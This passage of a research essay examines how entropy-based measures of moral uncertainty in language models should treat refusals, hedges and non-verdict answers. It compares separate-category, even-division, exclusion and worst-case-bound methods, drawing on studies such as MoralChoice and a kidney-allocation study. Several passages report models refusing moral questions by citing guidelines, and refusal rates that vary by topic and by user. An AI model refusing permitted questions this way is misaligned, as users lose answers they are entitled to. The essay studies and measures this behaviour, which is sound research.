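In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025, revised 2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models similar choices and compared the results with data from human participants. The first version tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, and the revision added Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Each model went through the series of pairs 60 times at a temperature of 1, the default setting for randomness, with its earlier answers in view.

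The models varied little even without a coin option. About 17% of the human choices went to the less popular patient in a pair. Each of the eight original models went against its own usual choice between 0.2% and 6.3% of the time.

Adding "Flip a coin" to the list of options changed little. People chose it fairly evenly across the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. When the researchers repeated the test at temperatures of 0 and 2, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never chose it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose it at a temperature of 2, but they also often produced gibberish there, so this is weak evidence of indecision.

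The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller open models on human decisions, some of which were coin flips. They used 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested the models on ten more from each. Before training, none of the models flipped a coin. Afterwards they flipped often, and their accuracy at predicting people's decisions rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. But over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

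When non-verdicts count as a separate category, training can therefore raise their share from zero without teaching a model to hesitate where people do. Any rise in entropy after such training could come simply from the model learning to flip sometimes.

### A model that always refuses

This treatment is hardest to defend when a model refuses every time. The model's estimated entropy is 0 bits, the same as for a model that always answers "wrong", although a refusal is not a verdict.

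Something close to this happened in the kidney study when Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier answers from the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro then chose to flip a coin every time on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. Its entropy on those pairs would be 0 bits, the same as if it had chosen the lighter drinker every time.

A defender can reply that zero entropy is right for both models because each always gives the same kind of answer, and that the researcher should report the most common category beside the entropy. This would distinguish "0 bits, all refusals" from "0 bits, all 'wrong'". Friedman's account supports this reply, since she regards suspended judgment as a settled attitude. Someone who always answers "I don't know" has a stable position, which zero entropy correctly reflects.

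However, this person is still undecided about whether the lie is wrong. The reply therefore supports using entropy to measure how predictable a model's answers are, but not using it alone to measure moral uncertainty. We can't even appeal to a settled attitude when a model refuses by citing its provider's guidelines, because that answer expresses no position on the lie.

The problem also affects models that refuse only some of the time. Suppose a model's verdicts always split three to one, as in the example. Its entropy is 0.81 bits if it never declines to judge, rises to a maximum of 1.46 bits when it declines about 36% of the time, and then falls, returning to 0.81 bits at about 82%. A model that always gives a verdict can therefore have the same entropy as one that rarely does.

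Researchers can also easily lose the labels when they average over many questions. Suppose one model splits evenly between two verdicts on each of 100 questions, so its average entropy is 1 bit. Another does the same on 50 questions and refuses every time on the other 50. Its average is 0.5 bits, which makes it look half as uncertain, though it gave no verdict on half the questions. The researcher also needs to report the share of non-verdicts and the entropy of the verdicts, which are more informative than the total entropy for moral questions.

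### How many categories to allow

Splitting a category can raise the entropy but never lower it. In the example, the entropy is 1.46 bits when the eight non-verdict answers form one category. It rises to 1.78 bits if the two refusals are separated from the six answers that discuss the lie without settling it, and to 2.06 bits if those six are also split into conditionals and both-sides summaries. None of the increase comes from disagreement between "permissible" and "wrong".

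Some of those distinctions are worth recording, such as the one between "I don't know", which expresses indecision about the lie, and "my guidelines don't let me judge", which does not. But finer categories are harder to apply consistently, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's coders already had trouble deciding which answers belonged in a single "No Verdict" category.

The reasons behind indecision are even harder to sort. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted mathematical models of indecision to the choices of 106 people who had each flipped a coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal. For 22 others, it was a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving. No single explanation was clearly best. All of these people had selected the same words, "flip a coin", so sorting answers by their wording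 would not have separated them.

Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with each of four options in turn that gave a reason, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose the indecisive option, but its wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked it. So when a prompt lists the options, the wording of the indecisive one can change the non-verdict share.

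A single non-verdict category seems best for the main entropy figure. It should exclude "either choice is permissible" and "the options are on a par", because both are verdicts. Researchers can still publish the counts for each kind of answer, and readers can use the grouping rule for entropy to add the finer distinctions later. Studies that use different numbers of categories have different maximum entropies (1.58 bits for three and 2.32 bits for five), so their totals aren't directly comparable.

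## The case for counting them as uncertainty

The uncertainty treatment counts answers such as "I can't say whether that would be wrong" as evidence of doubt, so the estimate rises as they become more common. The separate-category treatment assigns 0 bits to a model that gives this answer twenty times out of twenty, and so fails to measure the doubt those answers plainly express.

Research on factual errors gives this reading some support. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "I don't know" is not a hallucination because, unlike a confident error, it warns the reader that the model may be wrong. They tested seven uncertainty-based error detectors on questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. The average score was highest, at 0.61 out of 1, for questions where the model never found the right answer but admitted uncertainty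 under at least one test condition. Questions it always got wrong with confidence averaged 0.54, and those it sometimes got right averaged 0.43.

Kim and colleagues point out that this ranking is a fault in a hallucination detector, but it is the correct order for a measure of doubt. The scores varied widely between detectors, so the ranking is only a tendency.

### The majority-refusal rule

The original work on semantic entropy contains a precedent for counting refusals as uncertainty. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, they generated six questions that it might answer and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They then computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. But if more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided",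 "unknown" or "unclear", they treated the uncertainty as maximal.

Without the rule, a claim that GPT-4 never repeated could look less uncertain than one it repeated once. If GPT-4 replied "unknown" three times, those replies would form one cluster and the original claim another, giving 0.81 bits. Two answers naming one town and two naming another would give 1 bit. The paper gives no number for "maximal", but the entropy of four answers can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which it reaches only when all four differ.

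The four strings suit short factual answers better than moral ones. The biography prompts asked for very short answers, so the rule mainly had to catch outright refusals. Applied to moral answers, it would miss "It depends on whether they have asked for the truth", "I don't know whether that would be wrong" and "I won't judge it". It would also wrongly catch "The consequences are unclear, but the lie is wrong", which is a verdict. A version for ethics would need a human coder or a language model to recognise non-verdict answers.

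The rule's threshold is a bigger problem. In the twenty-answer example, eight answers give no verdict. That is not more than half, so the rule has no effect and the eight go through ordinary clustering. The same would happen with ten. With eleven, the rule would override the nine remaining verdicts, even if all nine agreed.

Suppose a model gives seven answers of "permissible", three of "wrong" and ten refusals that form one cluster, for an entropy of 1.44 bits. If one "permissible" then becomes a refusal, the estimate becomes the maximum. That is 4.32 bits if "maximal" means twenty different meanings. If it means an even split between the two verdicts, the maximum is only 1 bit, so the extra refusal lowers the estimated uncertainty.

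This sudden jump mattered less in the biography experiment because the researchers averaged the entropy over six questions per claim. If the entropy of one question jumped from 0.81 to 2 bits, the average would rise by only 0.2 bits. When a researcher studies a single moral question, there is no averaging to reduce the jump.

### Dividing the answers evenly

A smoother method shares each non-verdict answer equally among the possible verdicts. If there are k verdicts, and one of them makes up a fraction q of the verdicts given, its new share of all the answers is

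(1 − r)q + r/k.

In the example, "permissible" gets 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4/2 = 0.65 and "wrong" gets 0.35, so the entropy is 0.93 bits. As r grows, the shares move steadily towards an even split, so the entropy can't fall. The table shows the results for a model whose verdicts always divide three to one and whose non-verdict answers form a single cluster.

| Non-verdict answers out of 20 | Separate category | Majority-refusal rule | Even division |
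| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 1.30 | Maximum | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.88 | Maximum | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 | Maximum | 1 |

Dividing the answers that lack a verdict in proportion to the verdicts the model does give is equivalent to treating them as missing data. In the example, the eight answers would add six to "permissible" and two to "wrong", making fifteen and five. The ratio is still three to one, so the entropy is 0.81 bits, the same as if the researcher had left the eight answers out. In general, (1 − r)q + rq = q, so a verdict's share q does not depend on r, the share of answers without a verdict. Proportional division also gives no result for a model that never gives a verdict.

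Even division also has a formal basis in evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign weight to a set of possible answers as well as to a single answer. Weight on a set means that the true answer is known to be in the set and nothing more is known. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, turn these weights into ordinary probabilities by dividing each one equally among the members of its set:

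P(θ) = Σ m(A)/|A|,

where m(A) is the weight on set A, |A| is the number of answers in it, and the sum runs over every set that contains the answer θ.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. In one scenario the sampled answers account for 80% of the model's total probability, and in another for only 40%. Ordinary semantic entropy rescales both to 100% and gives the same figure. Their method assigns the missing 20% or 60% to the set of all possible answers, which gives an entropy of 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

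Their method improved error detection on factual questions, but the weight they divided came from answers missing from the sample, so those results don't test even division of refusals. The formula still applies to refusals. With 0.45 on "permissible", 0.15 on "wrong" and 0.40 on the set containing both, it again gives 0.65 and 0.35. It can also handle partial answers. If the possible verdicts are "required", "optional" and "wrong", the reply "it isn't wrong" should count half towards "required" and half towards "optional".

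Researchers already use something like even division when they test whether models know how likely they are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to answer four-option questions and state their confidence. It counted each refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better. Scherrer and colleagues' survey of moral beliefs similarly defaults to 0.5 for its two-option scenarios.

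The non-verdict share can also serve as an uncertainty measure alone. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes sampling 100 answers to each factual question and using the fraction of refusals to predict whether the model would be wrong. This fraction changes gradually and doesn't require a list of verdicts. But it ignores disagreement among the verdicts, so it can't distinguish a model that always answers "wrong" from one whose verdicts are split ten to ten.

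### Doubt stated inside an answer

The same argument applies to hedged verdicts. Suppose all twenty answers are "It's about 70% likely that the lie is permissible." They mean the same thing, so they form one cluster and the semantic entropy is 0 bits. Yet each answer expresses a credence of 0.7 in one verdict and 0.3 in the other, a distribution with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

A researcher can capture this doubt by averaging the stated credences before computing the entropy. Let pᵢ be the credence in "permissible" stated in answer i, and p̄ the average over all the answers. With two verdicts, the total entropy is h(p̄), where h is the entropy of a two-way split. Even division is the special case in which a flat "permissible" counts as 1, a flat "wrong" as 0 and a non-verdict answer as 0.5.

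The total is the average of h(pᵢ), which measures the doubt expressed in each answer, plus a remainder that comes from differences between the answers. The remainder is zero only if the credence is the same in every answer. In the table, three very different sets of twenty answers have the same total.

| Twenty answers | Semantic entropy | Total from average credence | Stated inside the answers | Spread across the answers |
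| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All "70% likely permissible" | 0 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| Fourteen "permissible", six "wrong" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Ten "95% likely permissible", ten "45% likely permissible" | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Semantic entropy doesn't reflect the doubt in the first row. In the third row, it is the full 1 bit because the two meanings are equally common, regardless of how far apart they are.

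Most hedges are words, so the researcher also has to convert them to numbers, for example with a fixed scale. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7, "very good chance" 0.7 to 0.8 and "almost certain" 0.9 to 1. If we take the midpoints as probabilities, twenty answers of "likely permissible" give an entropy of 0.93 bits, and twenty of "almost certainly permissible" give 0.29.

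Suppose four of the nine "permissible" answers in the running example had been "likely permissible". Counting each of those four as a credence of 0.65 and each of the eight non-verdict answers as 0.5 gives an average credence of 0.58 and an entropy of 0.98 bits. This still counts a flat verdict as complete certainty, which is probably too strong, because people often say something is wrong without meaning that they couldn't be mistaken.

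A language model can also read each answer and score how confident it sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.884 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings and people's ratings of short answers.

The scoring instructions need checking, however. Under one prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the judge extracts each assertion and rates how decisively the answer states it. If the answer avoids the question, the judge must record an empty assertion with a decisiveness of 1.0, the highest possible score. This may be sensible for finding unjustified assertions, since an evasive answer makes none. But a researcher who averaged those scores to measure moral doubt would count every refusal as complete confidence.

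### Whether stated confidence matches the samples

Averaging credences would be easier to defend if models hedged most on the questions where their sampled answers disagreed most. Recent studies have found only a weak match between the two. They usually estimate a model's confidence in an answer as the fraction of further samples that don't contradict it, and compare this with how decisive the wording sounds. On the scale explained in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), 1 is a perfect match, 0.5 is no relation and 0 is a complete inversion. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for state-of-the-art models.

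A model might still use hedges consistently on a scale of its own, such as one where "perhaps" marks high confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the sampling consistency of the sentences in which the model used it. The averages for different phrases were close together, although consistency usually ranged over the whole scale from 0 to 1. The averages also varied between subjects. Predictions of consistency based on the averages from one dataset were off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, for new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for other datasets.

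The order of the phrases was more stable than their values, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether an answer is hedged may be informative even when the choice between "likely" and "probably" is not. No single conversion table is likely to suit every model and subject.

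Asking for a percentage doesn't solve the problem, at least for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by the models' output probabilities. If a model's stated confidence is always near the maximum, averaging its credences adds almost nothing to the entropy of its verdicts.

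A mismatch between stated confidence and samples doesn't show that the samples are the better guide. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures on 100 trivia questions with two model families. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.956 and 0.937, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement with three further samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples gave the same wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, so sampling alone gave no sign of doubt in those cases. The study is small, and token probabilities or agreement between samples performed better in other studies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure performs best can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

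The value of hedges may also depend on the kind of question. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with Llama 2 models that counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The count was almost useless for predicting wrong answers, with a score of 0.53 against 0.69 for semantic entropy, but it identified about half of the questions that had no answer. Contested moral questions arguably have more in common with unanswerable questions than with trivia, which is a reason not to dismiss hedges in ethics just because they predict factual errors poorly.

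It seems better to report stated doubt and spread separately, as in the last two columns of the table above, because the two often diverge and moral questions have no answer key for choosing between them. Their sum is still useful, but on its own it doesn't show whether a model expresses doubt or confidently contradicts itself.

### Non-verdict answers that don't express doubt

Some refusals do not reflect uncertainty. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals were to questions asking for a particular word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the majority of those refusals were about copyright. A model might have known the word and declined to reproduce it, but the scoring rule still recorded a guess at 25% confidence. Similarly, a model that responds to a moral question with "My guidelines don't let me judge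 that" may not be uncertain about the answer.

A model may reply "unknown" to a question it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment on true-or-false questions to which models had replied "unknown" when the prompt offered that option. The researchers removed the option and asked again. Guessing would be right half the time, so if a fraction P of a model's new answers was correct, it knew the answers to a fraction of about 2P − 1. This estimate was about 32% overall and ranged from 5% to 67% across combinations of model and dataset. For roughly a third of those questions, dividing the "unknown" reply evenly between true and false would have recorded a full bit of uncertainty about something the model could answer.

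The wording of a prompt also affects how often models express doubt. Kim and colleagues compared instructions that asked only for an answer with instructions that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know". Among questions the models initially got wrong, the share labelled as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, while the share labelled as persistent confident error fell from 36% to 4%. This mildly supports counting such answers as uncertainty, since it suggests that the invitation brings out doubt that confident answers had concealed. But a question could be labelled as expressed uncertainty only if the model never found the right answer, so the figures don't measure how often models also said "I don't know" about things they knew.

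A conditional answer can also express complete confidence. "It's permissible unless they have asked for the truth, and then it's wrong" leaves no doubt about either case. A model that gave this answer every time would score 1 bit under even division, the same as a model that always said "I have no idea".

One response is to divide only the answers that express indecision. Leaving out the two refusals in the example and dividing the other six answers gives 0.92 bits. Leaving out the four conditionals as well gives 0.86 bits. Both are close to the original 0.93 because the example contains twelve verdicts. If a model always cites its guidelines, dividing its answers gives 1 bit, while leaving them out gives no estimate, which is the more honest result.

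Even the clearest expressions of doubt don't imply that a model would split its answers evenly if it had to choose. In McElfresh and colleagues' kidney survey, some participants could choose to flip a coin and others could not. Dividing the coin-flip answers equally between the other options understated the majorities among participants who couldn't choose a coin flip. An equal split is best understood as a way to represent indecision, not as a prediction of what the model would choose.

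### Which verdicts are possible

Dividing an answer evenly among verdicts also requires a list of possible verdicts, and the result depends on that list. Twenty statements of "I don't know" give an entropy of 1 bit if the possible verdicts are "permissible" and "wrong", 1.58 bits if there are three and 2 bits if there are four. In the running example, adding "required" to the list raises the entropy from 0.93 bits to 1.36, even though none of the twenty answers called the lie required.

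Evidence theory makes this assumption explicit but doesn't remove it. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues list the meanings in the sample and add one item for all other answers. For the example, this also gives three possibilities and 1.36 bits. The extra item makes sense for a question about a coronation, since the model might have named another monarch, but it represents nothing if every act is either permissible or wrong.

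Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log₂ k, helps with a model that never gives a verdict, because the result is then 1 however many verdicts are on the list. It doesn't fully solve the problem for mixed answers. The example scores 0.93 with two verdicts and 0.86 with three, so adding a verdict now lowers the measured uncertainty. Researchers should therefore fix the list before sampling, basing it on the verdicts the question allows rather than those that appear in the answers.

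## The case for treating them as missing data

Leaving out non-verdict answers avoids the question of how to share them among the verdicts. Adding "required" to the list of possible verdicts no longer changes the result for the dying relative, where the entropy of the twelve verdicts stays at 0.81 bits because none of the twenty answers called the lie required.

The argument for this figure applies if the researcher wants to know how the model would judge the lie. "My guidelines don't let me judge that" gives no information either way, so it should neither raise nor lower the estimate. Pollsters have the same problem when a voter won't name a candidate. They don't count "declined to say" as a candidate or assume that the voter is undecided.

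Excluding non-verdicts also stops differences in refusal rates from looking like differences in moral judgment. Suppose two models both split their verdicts three to one, but one always gives a verdict and the other does so 60% of the time. Both score 0.81 bits if we leave out the non-verdicts. The second model scores 1.46 bits if we count them as a separate category, and 0.93 if we divide them evenly between the two verdicts. If its refusals come from a company rule about sensitive topics, equal scores for the two models seem right.

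The argument is weaker for some other non-verdict answers, because excluding them discards information. "I don't know whether that would be wrong" is some evidence about how the model would judge, and "It depends on whether they have asked for the truth" suggests a verdict for each of two cases.

It is also unclear whether anything is missing when a model refuses. A voter who declines to answer usually has a preference, but a model that generates each answer afresh may have no verdict behind a refusal. Researchers can still define the missing verdict as the one the model would have given if it couldn't refuse, but the result may then depend on how they prevent refusal.

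### When exclusion is safe

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians building on his work now distinguish three kinds of missing data.

| Kind | What the chance of a missing verdict depends on | Moral example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | Nothing relevant | A server error deletes eight of the twenty replies |
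| Missing at random | Only things the researcher has recorded | The model refuses more often when the prompt mentions the relative's religion, but equally often whichever verdict it would have given |
| Missing not at random | The missing verdict itself | The model refuses mostly when it would have said "wrong", perhaps because training discouraged it from criticising users |

A server error only shrinks the sample, but refusals that depend on the wording need an adjustment. Suppose a researcher asks about the lie in two wordings, 100 times each. With the first, the model always gives a verdict, and 90 of the 100 are "permissible". With the second, which mentions religion, it refuses 80 times and splits evenly between the two verdicts in the other 20 answers. Pooling all the verdicts gives 100 "permissible" out of 120, or 83%, and an entropy of 0.65 bits. Averaging the shares for the two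 wordings gives 70% and 0.88 bits. If refusals are unrelated to the verdict within each wording, the averaged result is what the researcher would expect had the model never refused.

At one fixed wording there is nothing to adjust for, so exclusion depends entirely on that proviso. Let p be the share of "permissible" verdicts the model would give if it never refused. Let a be its chance of refusing when the verdict would have been "permissible", and b its chance when the verdict would have been "wrong". Among the verdicts that the researcher sees, the odds of "permissible" against "wrong" are

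p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

These odds equal the true odds, p/(1 − p), only if a = b or the model would always give the same verdict. In the table, four quite different models each produce nine "permissible" answers, three "wrong" answers and eight answers without a verdict.

| Verdicts without refusals | Refuses instead of "permissible" | Refuses instead of "wrong" | True entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
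| 15 "permissible", 5 "wrong" | 40% | 40% | 0.81 bits |
| 10 "permissible", 10 "wrong" | 10% | 70% | 1 |
| 9 "permissible", 11 "wrong" | 0% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 17 "permissible", 3 "wrong" | 47% | 0% | 0.61 |

Exclusion gives 0.81 bits for all four models, which is correct only for the first. Sampling 2,000 answers instead of 20 wouldn't help, because all four would still produce the same proportions.

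Refusals often vary with recorded variables, and researchers can check for this. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports such checks for several experiments. In one, the motivation condition affected the rate of missing answers for every model. In another, no feature of the prompt clearly predicted missing answers. The patterns depended more on the experiment than on the model family, so a model's refusals may look random in one study but not be random in the next.

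Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found large differences of this kind when they asked models about contentious political topics after describing an invented user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. It refused 25.5% of the time when the invented user was conservative and 16.2% when the user was liberal.

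The researchers had recorded the topic and the user's politics, so they could limit the comparison to combinations of question and user profile that the model had answered for both liberals and conservatives. On a five-point scale, Claude's answers differed by 0.62 points between the two groups before this adjustment and 0.58 after it. The small change suggests that refusals linked to the recorded factors had little effect on the gap. It can't show whether refusals depended on the answers the model would otherwise have given, since nobody saw those answers.

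### The MoralChoice survey

MoralChoice, the best-known early survey of models' moral beliefs, excluded such answers, but not consistently. Scherrer and colleagues ran it in 2023 on 28 models, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and PaLM 2, all long since replaced. It had 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, and 687 low-ambiguity ones.

The researchers presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. The model had to choose A or B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. The researchers sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the others, then used a set of rules to match each answer to an action.

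In early trials, some models replied that the decision was the user's to make, or that an AI assistant couldn't make it. The researchers therefore added an instruction that limited the permitted answers and prohibited replies beginning with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". This usually produced an answer, but in the low-ambiguity scenarios, smaller models sometimes copied "I cannot" from the instruction and followed it with random text. The researchers did not count those replies as refusals.

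Some models still refused. Only PaLM 2 did so on the low-ambiguity scenarios, returning an empty answer about 1% of the time. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small models had relatively high refusal rates. Excluding refusals therefore removed answers mainly from the high-ambiguity scenarios, where the uncertainty was of most interest.

One of Claude v1.3's refusals was "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer." If that was a judgment of the options, as it seems to be, the model's choice was not missing at random.

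Scherrer and colleagues treated refusals and other invalid answers as missing data, excluding them when they calculated how likely a model was to choose each action. But if no valid answer remained for a scenario in a particular question form, they set the likelihood to 0.5, which counts refusals as an even split between the actions instead.

Switching to a likelihood of 0.5 when every answer is a refusal can change the entropy a lot. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and chooses the first action once, its likelihood of choosing that action is 1 and its entropy is 0 bits. If it refuses the tenth time too, the likelihood becomes 0.5 and the entropy 1 bit. The survey's main uncertainty measure reduced this effect by averaging the likelihoods over the six forms before computing entropy. If the other five forms always yielded the first action, one more refusal would raise that measure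 from 0 to 0.41 bits.

The rule also affects how we read one of the survey's main findings, that seven models showed clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy was 0.7 bits, or roughly an 80–20 split. Two of the seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2, refused relatively often, so their apparent decisiveness reflects the answers that were not excluded, along with any likelihoods the researchers had set to 0.5.

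### Asking again until the model complies

Another way to deal with a refusal is to repeat the question. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons that 85 models gave when choosing whom a self-driving car should save. They wrote 640 dilemmas and usually sampled each model five times per dilemma. If a model refused or, more often, failed to follow the required format, they asked again, up to ten times in total.

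Most models needed fewer than two attempts per dilemma on average, though the researchers described some as "much more stubborn". They suspected that many apparent refusals were formatting problems, and noticed that subtle changes to the prompt could affect the final response rate fairly strongly.

If every attempt uses the same prompt and starts afresh, asking again when the model gives no verdict has the same effect as excluding that answer. A model that gives three "permissible" verdicts for every "wrong" one will still do so, on average, if the researcher collects twenty verdicts instead of twelve. Any bias from refusals that depend on the verdict the model would otherwise have given also remains.

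Asking again until every model has given the same number of verdicts does remove one source of unfairness between models. Entropy estimates tend to be too low when there are few answers, and exclusion leaves fewer answers for models that refuse more. If a model's verdicts split three to one, its true entropy is 0.81 bits, but the discrete estimate averages 0.75 bits with twelve verdicts and only 0.59 with four. A model that declines to judge sixteen times out of twenty will therefore tend to look more certain than one that declines eight times, even if their judgments are equally divided.

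Repeating a question until the model gives a verdict can hide how often it refuses. If each attempt fails with probability r, the average number of attempts needed is 1/(1 − r), so an average of just under two corresponds to a failure rate of nearly one half. A model that fails nine times out of ten will still give a verdict within ten attempts about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Researchers who retry should also report how often the first attempt succeeded.

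Answers obtained by retrying may also differ from those given straight away. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured a gap of 0.62 points between answers to liberal and conservative users overall, but 0.47 among the answers recovered by retrying. The model refused far more often on some topics than on others, so the recovered answers probably covered a different mix of topics, and the comparison is only suggestive.

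Forbidding refusals, as MoralChoice did, differs from treating them as missing data because it changes the prompt. The added instruction may change the model's verdicts even in answers that would not have been refusals. A researcher can test for this by comparing verdicts with and without the instruction on questions the model rarely refuses.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher can also leave the missing verdicts unknown and work out every result they allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting this way. He argues that assuming data are missing at random is "rarely credible" outside ideal randomised experiments. He also distinguishes uncertainty due to a small sample from uncertainty that would remain however large the sample grew. Unexplained refusals cause the second kind.

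The method uses the law of total probability. Let x be the unknown share of the missing verdicts that would have been "permissible". The overall share is then

P(permissible) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4x = 0.45 + 0.4x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the share lies between 0.45 and 0.85. This interval is 0.4 wide, the same as the non-verdict share. Excluding the non-verdict answers amounts to assuming that x = 0.75, and dividing them evenly amounts to assuming that x = 0.5.

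Entropy's maximum may fall inside the interval, so checking only the endpoints can miss it. Entropy reaches 1 bit when the overall share is 0.5, which happens if one of the eight missing verdicts is "permissible" and seven are "wrong". It is lowest, at 0.61 bits, when all eight are "permissible", which gives seventeen "permissible" verdicts and three "wrong". The separate-category figure of 1.46 bits is above this range because it also measures whether the model gives a verdict.

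More generally, suppose the more common verdict makes up a fraction q of the verdicts given. The lowest possible entropy is h((1 − r)q + r), where h is the entropy of a two-way split. The highest is 1 bit if (1 − r)q is at most one half, and h((1 − r)q) otherwise. The table shows these bounds for a model whose verdicts always split three to one.

| Non-verdict answers out of 20 | Exclusion | Possible share of "permissible" | Possible entropy |
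| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 bits | 0.75 | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 20 | No result | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Exclusion gives the same figure in every row except the last, although the evidence for that figure gets steadily weaker down the table. The ranges don't include sampling error, which a researcher would need to add, especially in the lower rows.

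One objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious approach to survey nonresponse in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed it for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data establish. Researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

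An intermediate assumption is often reasonable. Among the verdicts given in the example, the odds of "permissible" are 3 to 1. Suppose the odds among the missing verdicts are between half and twice that, so between 1.5 to 1 and 6 to 1. The overall share of "permissible" verdicts then lies between 0.69 and 0.79, and the entropy between 0.74 and 0.89 bits. A reader who finds this range of odds too narrow can widen it and recalculate.

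Separating types of missing answer can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. Assuming that these results were missing for reasons unrelated to HIV status gave narrower bounds than treating every missing result as a possible refusal. Formatting failures in moral surveys may deserve similar treatment. If two of the eight non-verdict answers had been garbled replies unrelated to the verdict, we could drop them and compute the bounds from the other eighteen answers. The share of "permissible" would then lie between 0.50 and 0.83, and the entropy between 0.65 and 1 bit.

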